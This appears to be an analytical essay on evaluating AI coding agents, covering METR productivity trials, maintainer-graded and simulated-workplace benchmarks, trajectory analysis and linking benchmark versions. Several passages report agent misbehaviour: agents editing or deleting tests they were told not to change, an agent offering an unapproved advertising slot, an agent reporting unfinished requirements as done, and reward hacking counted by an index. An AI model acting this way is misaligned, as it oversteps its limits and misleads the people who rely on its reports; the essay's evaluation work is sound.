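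By September, the description that OpenAI's models "do what you say" was about seven months old and would have misled a buyer who chose Astra because of it. Parrott reported in *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* that Astra tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need. When a colleague asked it for a cosy island scene, it included a guided breathing exercise.

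Changes can be even more abrupt. Mowshowitz quotes one user who loved Opus 4.5 and couldn't stand OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, then reported the exact reverse a day later, after both companies had released new models.

### How well do people judge their own speed?

Many reviewers say that an agent makes them faster. The best evidence about such claims comes from METR's trials, although these compared working with AI to working without it, not one agent with another.

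Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of those conditions. When the rules allowed AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

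S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. A negative S means that AI saved time.

| | S | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect, even after they had finished the work. Outside experts did worse, predicting time savings of 38% to 39%. The developers' mistake was specifically about AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

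Screen recordings suggest why developers might misjudge how long their work takes with AI. When they used it, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem to take less time, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

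The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to today's agents, because the tools are nearly two years old, the projects were large and demanding, and the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more for reading reviews today. A reviewer who writes that one agent saves more time than another has to imagine how long the same job would have taken with the other agent, just as METR's developers had to imagine working without AI. Reporting that Codex left out the checkout page doesn't require that kind of guess. The trial is therefore a strong reason to distrust impressions of speed, but a much weaker reason to distrust reports of specific events.

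### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals, which both include no effect, ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

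METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide a real saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI saves 3 of the 20 hours, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

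METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more confidently describes a material acceleration, but the cautious version fits the intervals better. A participant in the first trial gives some informal support for the change in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He could believe that the early tools had slowed him down, but found this much harder to believe of the models released over the following months.

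Surveys are easier to run but depend on the same judgement that the first trial called into question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table.

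METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 result made its staff more realistic, though they may also have overcorrected or had different work. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

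### Loyalty, access and small samples

People can hold on to their expectations even when their experience contradicts them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Most reviewers also know which company's agent they are using, and have often liked or disliked its earlier models. Shipper predicted that people who already preferred Codex would love the new version and that Opus users would stay with Opus. Some of this loyalty makes sense, because users have learned to work with the agent they know, but it also means that reviewers' verdicts partly reflect their existing preferences. Blind preference tests, which hide the agents' names, can reduce this effect.

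A verdict is more convincing when it goes against the reviewer's known preference. Kan and colleagues describe SemiAnalysis as famous for promoting Claude, but most of its engineers began switching between Claude and Codex after trying GPT-5.5. At Every, a developer whom Shipper and Parrott call the resident Claude Code loyalist started using GPT-5.4 every day.

However, both tests relied on early access. SemiAnalysis was part of OpenAI's alpha programme, which it disclosed, and Every had used GPT-5.4 for a week by launch day. Most readers couldn't repeat the tests when the reviews came out. Early testers may also be unusually skilled users, so an agent that suits them could frustrate a beginner.

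Small samples limit all these reviews. Every's scores come from four tasks, and SemiAnalysis's dashboard was one job. Both can show that an agent is capable of a particular mistake, but not how often it makes it.

Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily help, because people choose what to say. Mowshowitz noticed that users who compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3-Codex often favoured Codex. He suspected that users happy with Opus simply praised it, while frustrated users mentioned the competition. If he was right, more reactions would have had the same bias.

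### What hands-on reviewers can catch

Lambert's reviews also give a good reason to use the method. He reported that OpenAI's Codex models up to GPT-5.2 regularly failed at basic operations in git, the program most developers use to manage versions of their code. For example, they couldn't reliably create a new branch. He kept going back to Claude because of these failures, until he tried GPT-5.4 and found they were gone.

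SWE-bench could easily miss such a fault because it grades only the agent's patch. An agent can get full marks without ever creating a branch or opening a pull request, both of which a developer does several times a day. One frustrated user was enough to find the problem, because it happened regularly and was obvious when it did.

Reviewers also try work that no benchmark includes. Lambert uses agents for data analysis, file management and installing obscure software packages. One of Parrott's colleagues had Astra turn employee interviews into a training curriculum. Nobody could write a hidden test for that, but he could tell that the result was close to the course he wanted to teach.

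*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) uses the term "vibe-testing" for this practice, in which users try models on tasks like their own and judge the answers by personal criteria. It argues that people's reliance on vibe-testing shows that it captures something benchmarks miss. But their reliance is weak evidence, since METR's developers also relied on their impressions and were wrong. The git failures are better evidence, because other users could try the same operation and see whether it failed.

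Reviews are most useful when they include this kind of detail. Latent Space concluded that OpenAI had trained Astra to automate much of its own AI engineering, and described it building model benchmarks, managing budgets and collecting human ratings for about $100 over two days. Ronacher didn't know how to use the same model for software engineering at all. These verdicts are compatible because the jobs were different. An experiment can be worth $100 even if nobody reads its code again, but people have to maintain a programming language for years.

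## Which measurements capture more than whether the tests pass?

A hands-on reviewer can catch faults that hidden tests miss, but usually on only a few tasks. Researchers have tried to measure some of what such a reviewer notices on many tasks. They grade finished code as a maintainer would, put agents to work in simulated companies, count the actions agents take while working, and compare different agents' records and results.

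### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure more than whether the tests pass, and has since made it harder. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote grading criteria for tasks in their own code. Some criteria are blockers, which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. The rest cover qualities such as style and readability. The agent's score on a task is the weighted share of criteria that its change meets, or zero if the change fails any blocker.

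Suppose a task has two blockers worth 30% each, a readability criterion worth 25% and a style criterion worth 15%. A change that fails only the style criterion scores 85%, but one that fails only one blocker scores zero, even though it meets criteria worth 70%.

| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests; on complex tasks, an AI model first adapts the tests or the code so that harmless differences don't matter |
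| Existing features, build and formatting | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original, unfixed code |
| Scope | Limits on which files the agent changed and by how much |
| Code quality | An AI model reads the change and scores it against written instructions |

SWE-bench's hidden tests cover only the first row and part of the second. Unlike the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, the adapted tests also let an agent choose its own function names.

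In one FrontierCode task, the agent must send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

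FrontierCode measures whether the first version of a change is ready to merge. It gives a nearly finished change the same score as a useless one, although a maintainer would probably have asked a human contributor to make a small correction to the nearly finished one. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

Cognition has since put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and it also exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. But FrontierCode also penalises unnecessary changes, so scores partly depend on which changes each maintainer considers unnecessary.

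The graders' reliability is harder to judge. Each task's author tries to get a good score with a bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. A Cognition researcher reviews every task. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over older benchmarks, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place they say that fewer wrong solutions are accepted than on SWE-bench Pro, and in another that there are fewer grading errors, counting both wrong solutions accepted and valid ones rejected, than on other leading benchmarks. They don't report how often the AI grader and a maintainer agree about code quality.

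*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) did report such a check for a benchmark of office work. Two people graded 150 runs and settled their disagreements. The AI judge agreed with them on 94.7% of the runs, and in the other eight it passed a run that they had failed. The judge had a list of specific criteria. When five models had to decide without the list whether an agent had handled its day well, four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. These results support FrontierCode's use of detailed criteria, but also suggest that its AI grader may be too lenient.

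Differences in code quality can also come from the harness a model runs in. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition runs models in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and its own Devin.

### Working among simulated colleagues

FrontierCode's agents still start with a written description of the task, but in a company, part of the job is finding out what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real projects, each set in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to gather requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions and make the changes. Private tests then check those changes.

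These are large jobs. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and the agent has eight hours. The average handoff note is about 200 words long, and the requirements missing from it are spread over six colleagues.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
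| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The target tests are the fail-to-pass tests. An agent completes an assignment only if it passes all the assignment's tests, which explains much of the gap between 63% and 8%. An agent that met each of six separate requirements 63% of the time would meet all six only about 6% of the time.

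That can't be the whole explanation, though. When Astra received the complete requirements at the start, it passed almost 79% of the target tests. By the same calculation, it should have completed about 24% of the assignments, but it still completed eight. Seed Evolving's pass rate also rose, by about 16 points, but it completed no more assignments. Most assignments therefore probably contain something that these models can't build even from a full specification. Some tests might also depend on details that the requirements leave out, as many did in SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders could check this, because the code and tasks are public.

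Opus 5.5's trajectories show where it lost requirements. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague told it to wait, Cornelißen reports. Requirements that it knew about but failed to implement accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement. Of 826 requirements that it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

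On other benchmarks, too, agents often get part of a task right without finishing it. In *Take It From Here* (2026), where agents take over an existing project, 184 of 219 submissions built correctly and broke nothing, but failed the test for the requested change. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that runs in Stripe's tests of payment integrations scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% passed every required check.

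### Are simulated colleagues a fair test?

GPT-5.6 Terra plays all of SWE-CoWork's colleagues, and an agent might do better or worse with human colleagues. Barres et al. tested part of this problem in CoworkerBench by giving three agents the same 30 tasks with three different models playing the colleagues. No agent's pass rate changed significantly, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also acknowledge that all three models may be more patient and cooperative than real colleagues.

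A human score would make SWE-CoWork's results easier to interpret. Barres and colleagues compared ten benchmarks, including SWE-CoWork, and found that only their own, CoworkerBench, reported human scores. Professionals working alone passed every check on 6.2% of CoworkerBench's workdays, but they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed. A developer who joined one of SWE-CoWork's companies in the morning and had to add 3,000 lines by evening would probably fail most assignments too. The 8% is good evidence that someone has to check these agents' work, but it doesn't show that an employee would do better.

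*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) separates leading models better than SWE-CoWork's completion rate, where Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one assignment. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues and a project that needed their help. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. However, ORGWorld tests office work rather than programming.

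CoworkerBench also measures whether an agent respects the limits of its job. In one task, an agent managing a television schedule has to deal with a cancelled show. In two of three runs, GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hadn't approved. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the purely technical checks but only 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. At higher effort, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often.

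A coding agent can overstep in the same way. Of SWE-CoWork's assignments, 94 explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, and agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. A tester who looks only at the pass rate might miss these violations or even reward them.

### Counting what the agent did

A tester can also look for such behaviour in trajectories, but harnesses record the same action differently. Reading a file might be a call to a special tool in one harness and a typed command in another. For *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote a program that sorts tool calls and typed commands into shared categories, such as searching, reading, editing and testing. They applied it to 143,209 trajectories from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings.

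The table covers some of what they counted and some things that only users or the finished work can show.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Tool calls, including failed ones | One script can do the work of ten separate calls |
| Searches | Share of actions spent finding and reading code | A careful agent and a lost one can both search a lot |
| Tests run | Test commands, and whether a test passed after the last edit | The tests may have nothing to do with the change |
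| Questions asked | Questions, and how many missing requirements they recovered | A colleague may never answer |
| Instructions dropped | Explicit instructions that the result breaks | A broken naming rule counts as much as a deleted test |
| Human corrections | Messages that ask the agent to undo or redo something | Some users fix small faults themselves |
| Time and cost | Totals per accepted result, including failed attempts | Busy servers and caching failures affect both |

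An agent's clarifying questions should be scored separately from its software, because an agent can misunderstand what the client wants or understand it and build it badly. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests both skills with 100 tasks in which an AI client gives incomplete requirements. Each agent gets one score for clarifying the requirements and another for the share of tasks in which its software passes every acceptance test.

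Process measures can distinguish agents with similar pass rates. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had pass rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests run. In 58 pairs, the agents clearly differed on at least three measures. When they compared two sets of runs by the same agent, they found differences like this less than 1% of the time.

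But more steps don't necessarily mean better work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared older models on SWE-bench. In one harness, Claude 3.5 took 32.7 steps per attempt and solved 23.9% of its tasks, while Claude 3.7 took 33.6 steps and solved 50.7%. GPT-4o took more steps than either and solved only 19.8%. Claude 4 took 64.8 steps and solved 59.0%, but each solved task cost $2.02, compared with $1.53 for Claude 3.7.

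Extra steps can come from careful checking or from repeating work without making progress, and only the trajectory shows which. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 31.3 actions per attempt at low effort and 54.4 at extra-high effort. More than half of the added actions were exploring and reading. The share of attempts in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The extra caution looks useful, but its value depends on how many faults the agent catches, which a count of steps doesn't measure.

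The amount of work in a step differs between models. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about half as many actions as GPT-5.4, but it made 72.1% of its edits with Python scripts, and a single script can change several files. The lower action count therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol did half as much work.

The automatic sorting also makes mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev compared it with labels on which at least five of six AI models agreed. It matched the main category for 82.4% of actions but the type of edit for only 68.8%. No person labelled the sample, so the labels could contain errors that the models share. Broad differences in how much two agents explore are therefore more trustworthy than small differences in how they edit.

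### Identifying an agent from its work

Testers choose the process measures above in advance, so they may miss the difference that matters most. Software can look for differences instead. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) did this for chat models, before today's agents existed. GPT-4o read pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposed traits that might distinguish the two models, such as formality or friendliness. Two AI judges then decided which answer in each new pair had more of each trait. The researchers discarded traits if the judges hardly agreed on them or if they hardly separated the models.

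A simple statistical model using the remaining traits was right 80% of the time when predicting which of two chat models had written an answer, but only 61% of the time when predicting which answer people preferred. VibeCheck missed two differences that human annotators had found. One was ChatGPT's tendency to interpret questions literally, which is similar to the trait Lambert and Shipper noticed in Codex.

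Coding agents can also be identified easily from how they work. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each agent's trajectories in eight numbers, including how much it read, how often it switched between types of action and how often it finished without a passing test. They left out the results, the number of actions and the names of the tools. They then made a profile of each agent from half of the projects and looked for the most similar profile from the other half. With 111 candidates, the match was the right agent 85.1% of the time.

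Accuracy was almost the same among the 107 agents that shared a harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain it. The agents hadn't all attempted the same tasks, which could have raised accuracy. But a separate test of 16 agents that had attempted the same tasks still reached 90.3% when matching profiles from some programming languages with profiles from others.

These results apply to profiles built from many trajectories. Oderinwale identified older agents from single trajectories with 85.7% accuracy, but some of those agents ran in harnesses with a fixed sequence of stages, which makes them much easier to recognise.

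A trait may help distinguish two agents without giving a buyer a reason to prefer either. For example, Opus 4.6 used a "quiet" option, which shortens the printed results, for 22.7% of its test commands, while Opus 5 used it for 99.8%.

Newer tools describe differences in words. StringSight uses language models to extract traits from many responses, groups similar traits and estimates how important each one is. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) presents a Scale AI system that looks for recurring failures across large sets of agent trajectories. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that having a language model list the differences between language models worked about as well overall as a more complicated method based on sparse autoencoders, which break text down into learned features.

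A plausible prose account of a trajectory can still be useless for predicting whether the attempt succeeded. Oderinwale tested various summaries for this purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best summary based directly on the actions scored 0.347. Two kinds of prose account scored 0.177 and 0.155, no better than random matching, which scored between 0.13 and 0.24.

### Which result do people prefer?

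A blind preference test uses votes instead of descriptions. In Code Arena, a user asks for a website, two unnamed models each build one, and the user tries both and votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,858 such comparisons and tested how well AI judges could predict the votes. A judge given only the code predicted 65.6% of the votes correctly. Accuracy rose to 69.1% when the judge also received a record of an AI agent clicking through the sites. A model trained on earlier votes reached 70.2%.

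People don't always agree with one another either. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers rejudged 470 earlier comparisons without knowing which models were involved. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. If Code Arena's voters are similar, even an excellent judge would agree with them only a little over 80% of the time, so 70% is a better result than it seems.

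| What researchers tried to predict | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat models wrote an answer (Dunlap and colleagues) | 80% | 50% |
| Which of those answers people preferred (Dunlap and colleagues) | 61% | 50% |
| Which of 111 agents produced a set of trajectories (Badertdinov and Golubev) | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Which of two websites a user preferred (Chi and colleagues) | 70.2% | 50% |

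It is therefore much easier to tell agents apart than to tell which one people will like.

Blind voting keeps brand loyalty from affecting the votes, but it favours what a voter can notice in a few minutes. Chi and colleagues kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the websites. In that time, a voter can see that a button is broken but won't find out whether the code will be easy to change next month. The researchers also removed ties, which makes preferences look clearer than they were. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), near-ties made up 41% of comparisons in BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena, a similar site for chat models. Telling two coding agents apart can therefore take a very large number of votes.

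### A standard for useful descriptions

Any description of an agent, whether a reviewer or a program wrote it, should let someone who has only the description predict the agent's behaviour on new tasks better than chance. "Opus feels warmer" fails this test unless the writer explains what a warmer agent does. "Agent A leaves out features that the user's example contains but the request doesn't mention, and agent B includes them" could pass. SemiAnalysis saw similar behaviour when GPT-5.5 left out a dashboard's homepage.

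A tester could check the claim about agents A and B like this:

1. Write 60 new tasks, each with an example that contains one feature the request doesn't mention.
2. Decide before the test what counts as including the feature.
3. Run both agents once on each task, with the same tools, limits and effort policy.
4. Remove the agents' names and have two people record whether each result includes the feature.
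5. Count the tasks on which only one agent included it.

Suppose both agents include the feature on 25 tasks and neither does on 10. The agents differ on another 25 tasks, and the description is right on the 18 where only B includes the feature and wrong on the seven where only A does. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 18 right about 2% of the time, so the claim passes. If the description were right on only 17, the chance of guessing at least that many would be about 5%, and the tester should run more tasks before publishing the claim.

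Even then, the first half of the claim is misleading by itself, because it could suggest that Agent A leaves out the feature every time, when it did so on 28 of the 60 tasks (47%). A better description would be "A leaves out such features about half the time, and B a little over a quarter of the time".

Longer descriptions need to be tested on readers, because different people may make different predictions from the same paragraph. The tester could show each reader both agents' results on 40 new tasks, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which agent produced which. A reader who guessed would get at least 26 right about 4% of the time. A reader who could tell the agents apart on 70% of tasks would get at least 26 right about 80% of the time.

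Readers might also recognise an agent from their own experience. The tester should therefore give a second group the same tasks without the description, and credit the description only with the first group's extra accuracy. If both groups get 28 right, the readers already knew the agents and the description did not help them.

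## How can a comparison stay valid while models and tools keep changing?

A tester who keeps the same tasks can compare this month's agents with last year's, but only until the leading agents solve nearly all the tasks or have trained on the answers. New tasks can separate the leaders again, but their scores can't be compared directly with the old scores.

Terminal-Bench shows both sides of this conflict. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the scores of six recent models on two versions of the test. The models scored between 88.3% and 92.8% on version 2.1, and between 20.3% and 57.9% on version 4. Cognition's own SWE-2 ranked first of the six on version 2.1 and fourth on version 4. A tester who stayed with version 2.1 would have missed most of these differences. But a reader who saw only that GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on version 2.1 and 57.9% on version 4 might think the model had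 become much worse.

### Linking an old test to a new one

School exam designers face the same problem every year, and they solve it by linking one test to another. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on AI benchmarks, describes the usual method, which relies on anchors. An anchor is either a task that appears in both tests or a test-taker who sits both. Students rarely sit both tests, but a tester can often run an old agent again.

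Suppose testers have run agent X on both an old and a new set of tasks, and a newcomer, agent Y, on only the new set.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 70% | 45% |
| Agent Y | Not tested | 55% |

If agent X scores 70% on the old tasks and 45% on the new ones, and agent Y attempts only the new tasks and scores 55%, comparing Y's 55% with X's 70% would make Y look worse, although Y beat X by 10 points on the tasks they both attempted. X's scores show that the new tasks are harder. Adding X's 25-point drop to Y's score would give Y an estimated 80% on the old tasks, but the same adjustment would give an agent that scored 80% on the new tasks an impossible 105% on the old ones.

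Log-odds avoid impossible scores. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the calculation has three steps:

1. X's log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 on the old tasks and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 on the new ones, so the new tasks are harder by 1.05.
2. Y's log-odds on the new tasks are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.
3. On the old tasks, Y's log-odds should therefore be 0.20 + 1.05 = 1.25, which corresponds to a score of 1/(1 + e^−1.25), or about 78%.

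A tester who only wants to know whether Y is better than X doesn't need this estimate, because both agents have taken the new test. Linking is useful for comparing Y with a third agent that scored 74% on the old tasks and is no longer available. But with 100 tasks in each set and one attempt at each, chance alone would give the estimate a 95% range of about 63% to 88%, so Y could be better or worse than the third agent.

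The calculation also assumes that both sets of tasks measure the same ability. Suppose the old tasks are bug fixes and the new ones are command-line jobs, at which Y is unusually good. Y might fix bugs no better than X and score 70% on the old tasks, 8 points below the estimate. Nobody could detect this error from the three scores in the table.

Errors in practice can be much larger. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 55.8% on version 4. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on the old version, which predicts about 60% on the new one with Fable as the anchor, but it scored 27.3%. The two versions may require different abilities, and the scores may come from different set-ups. The old scores are also so close to the ceiling that they are a poor measure of how far apart the models are.

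### Why one anchor is not enough

FrontierCode provides a better test of linking, because Cognition published scores for eight models on both version 1.1 and version 2.0. A tester can set aside one model's version 1.1 score, estimate it from the version 2.0 results, and compare the estimate with the published score.

| Anchors used | Estimate for Grok 4.7 | Estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
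| SWE-2 only | 56.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra only | 37.9% | 56.0% |
| Average of the other seven models | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Straight line through the other seven models | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| Actual score on version 1.1 | 47.6% | 54.6% |

An estimate based on a single anchor depends heavily on which model the tester chose as the anchor. Averaging seven anchors works for Grok 4.7, which is in the middle of the ranking, but not for Opus 5.5, which is at the top. The new version is harder for every model, but much harder for the weaker ones, so no single correction works for all of them.

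Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, handle this with a formula that gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Under this formula, a model's log-odds on one benchmark are a straight-line function of its log-odds on the other. A tester needs at least two anchors of different ability to draw the line, and more to average out random variation in scores.

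For FrontierCode, such a line estimates the scores of seven of the eight models to within 1.5 points. The exception is SWE-2, which scored 50.0% on version 1.1, while the other models' results predict 46.5%. This fits the suspicion that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, although a 3.5-point difference could also be luck.

Ho and colleagues applied their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models scored on three or fewer benchmarks because those models link too few benchmarks together. The resulting scale works well over long periods. It is too coarse for choosing among the leaders, because the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the rate the researchers measured.

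The formula also fails where models specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, its estimate was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic had focused more on code and Google more on images. Buyers of coding agents therefore have reason to be wary of comparisons linked through other kinds of test.

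### When an unchanged model gets a new score

METR had to do this kind of linking when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then measured 14 old models again.

| Model | Time horizon, old tasks | Time horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

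On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's. On the new tasks it was 59 times as long, although neither model had changed. Some of the difference was random noise, since the uncertainty ranges overlap, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

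METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, which could have caused the same kind of shift. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 minutes to 270, and Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Two other models did significantly better in the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained only a small share of the overall change. An anchor can show that something has changed, but finding the cause usually takes a separate test that changes one thing at a time.

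### An index with eight versions in seven months

Artificial Analysis has chosen to change its tests often. Version 2.1 of its Coding Agent Index, from November 2026, gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 tasks, tests whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA asks 124 questions about how a codebase works.

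Each agent attempts every task three times, for 966 attempts in all. The benchmarks have equal weights but different numbers of tasks, so one Terminal-Bench task can change the index by half a point, twice as much as a FrontierCode task.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, reports cost, time, safety refusals and reward hacking separately from the index, so a price cut doesn't look like an improvement in programming.

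Refusals and reward hacking affect the index, because a blocked or dishonest attempt scores zero. The published rates show how large the effect could be. If safety refusals block 2% of an agent's attempts, for example, they can have lowered its score by at most 2 points. When another model takes over after a refusal, Artificial Analysis scores the finished work as usual but still counts the refusal. The reward hacking rate includes only attempts that would otherwise have passed.

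The index has changed every month since its launch in May.

| Version (2026) | Writing and fixing code | Command-line work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May | Hard subset of SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1, June | DeepSWE 1.0 | – | – |
| 1.2 and 1.3, July | – | – | All-or-nothing grading, then a refinement of it |
| 1.4, August | – | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with reward hacking checks | – |
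| 1.5, September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge |
| 2.0, October | FrontierCode 1.1 | – | GPT-6 Luna as the judge, 127 criteria reworded |
| 2.1, November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | – |

Index values are therefore comparable only within one version. An agent that scored 65 in June and another that scored 60 in November answered the same questions about code, but their answers were graded under different rules. Their coding and command-line tasks also came from different benchmarks or benchmark versions.

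Scores on some of the individual benchmarks remain comparable. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, with the same instructions and working environments, but its graders are harder to cheat and reject fewer valid solutions. Artificial Analysis had saved what each agent produced, so it could apply the new graders to the old work without running the agents again. Any change in those scores comes from the grading. In a few cases, the new graders couldn't score the work, so the agent kept its old score.

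The same approach could work for SWE-Atlas, where the grading has changed four times but the questions still come from Scale AI. It can't link DeepSWE to FrontierCode, because their tasks are different. Linking those two benchmarks requires agents that have run on both, preferably several.

Keeping retired results available also helps. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 as separate series, which stops readers from drawing one trend line through both. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the tests that the company's general index no longer uses. But that index still uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the coding index uses 4.1, so readers have to check the version number even on one website.

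### The same games every time

Senko Rašić does nearly the opposite in *Vibecode Benchmarks*, where he asks new models to build the same few games in one attempt and publishes the results for anyone to play. By September 2026 there were four: a real-time strategy game, Minesweeper, a Minecraft-like game and a flying simulator. He has posted a strategy game from every Claude Opus model from 4.6 to 5.5, usually on the day the model was released.

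The collection has no scores, but a visitor can open a game from February next to one from September and judge both by today's standards. This is the same idea as regrading old Terminal-Bench work, and it works even if the old model is no longer available.

For recent entries, Rašić also gives the harness, effort setting, cost and time. Both models below ran in Claude Code at extra-high effort.

| | Claude Opus 5 (July 25) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22) |
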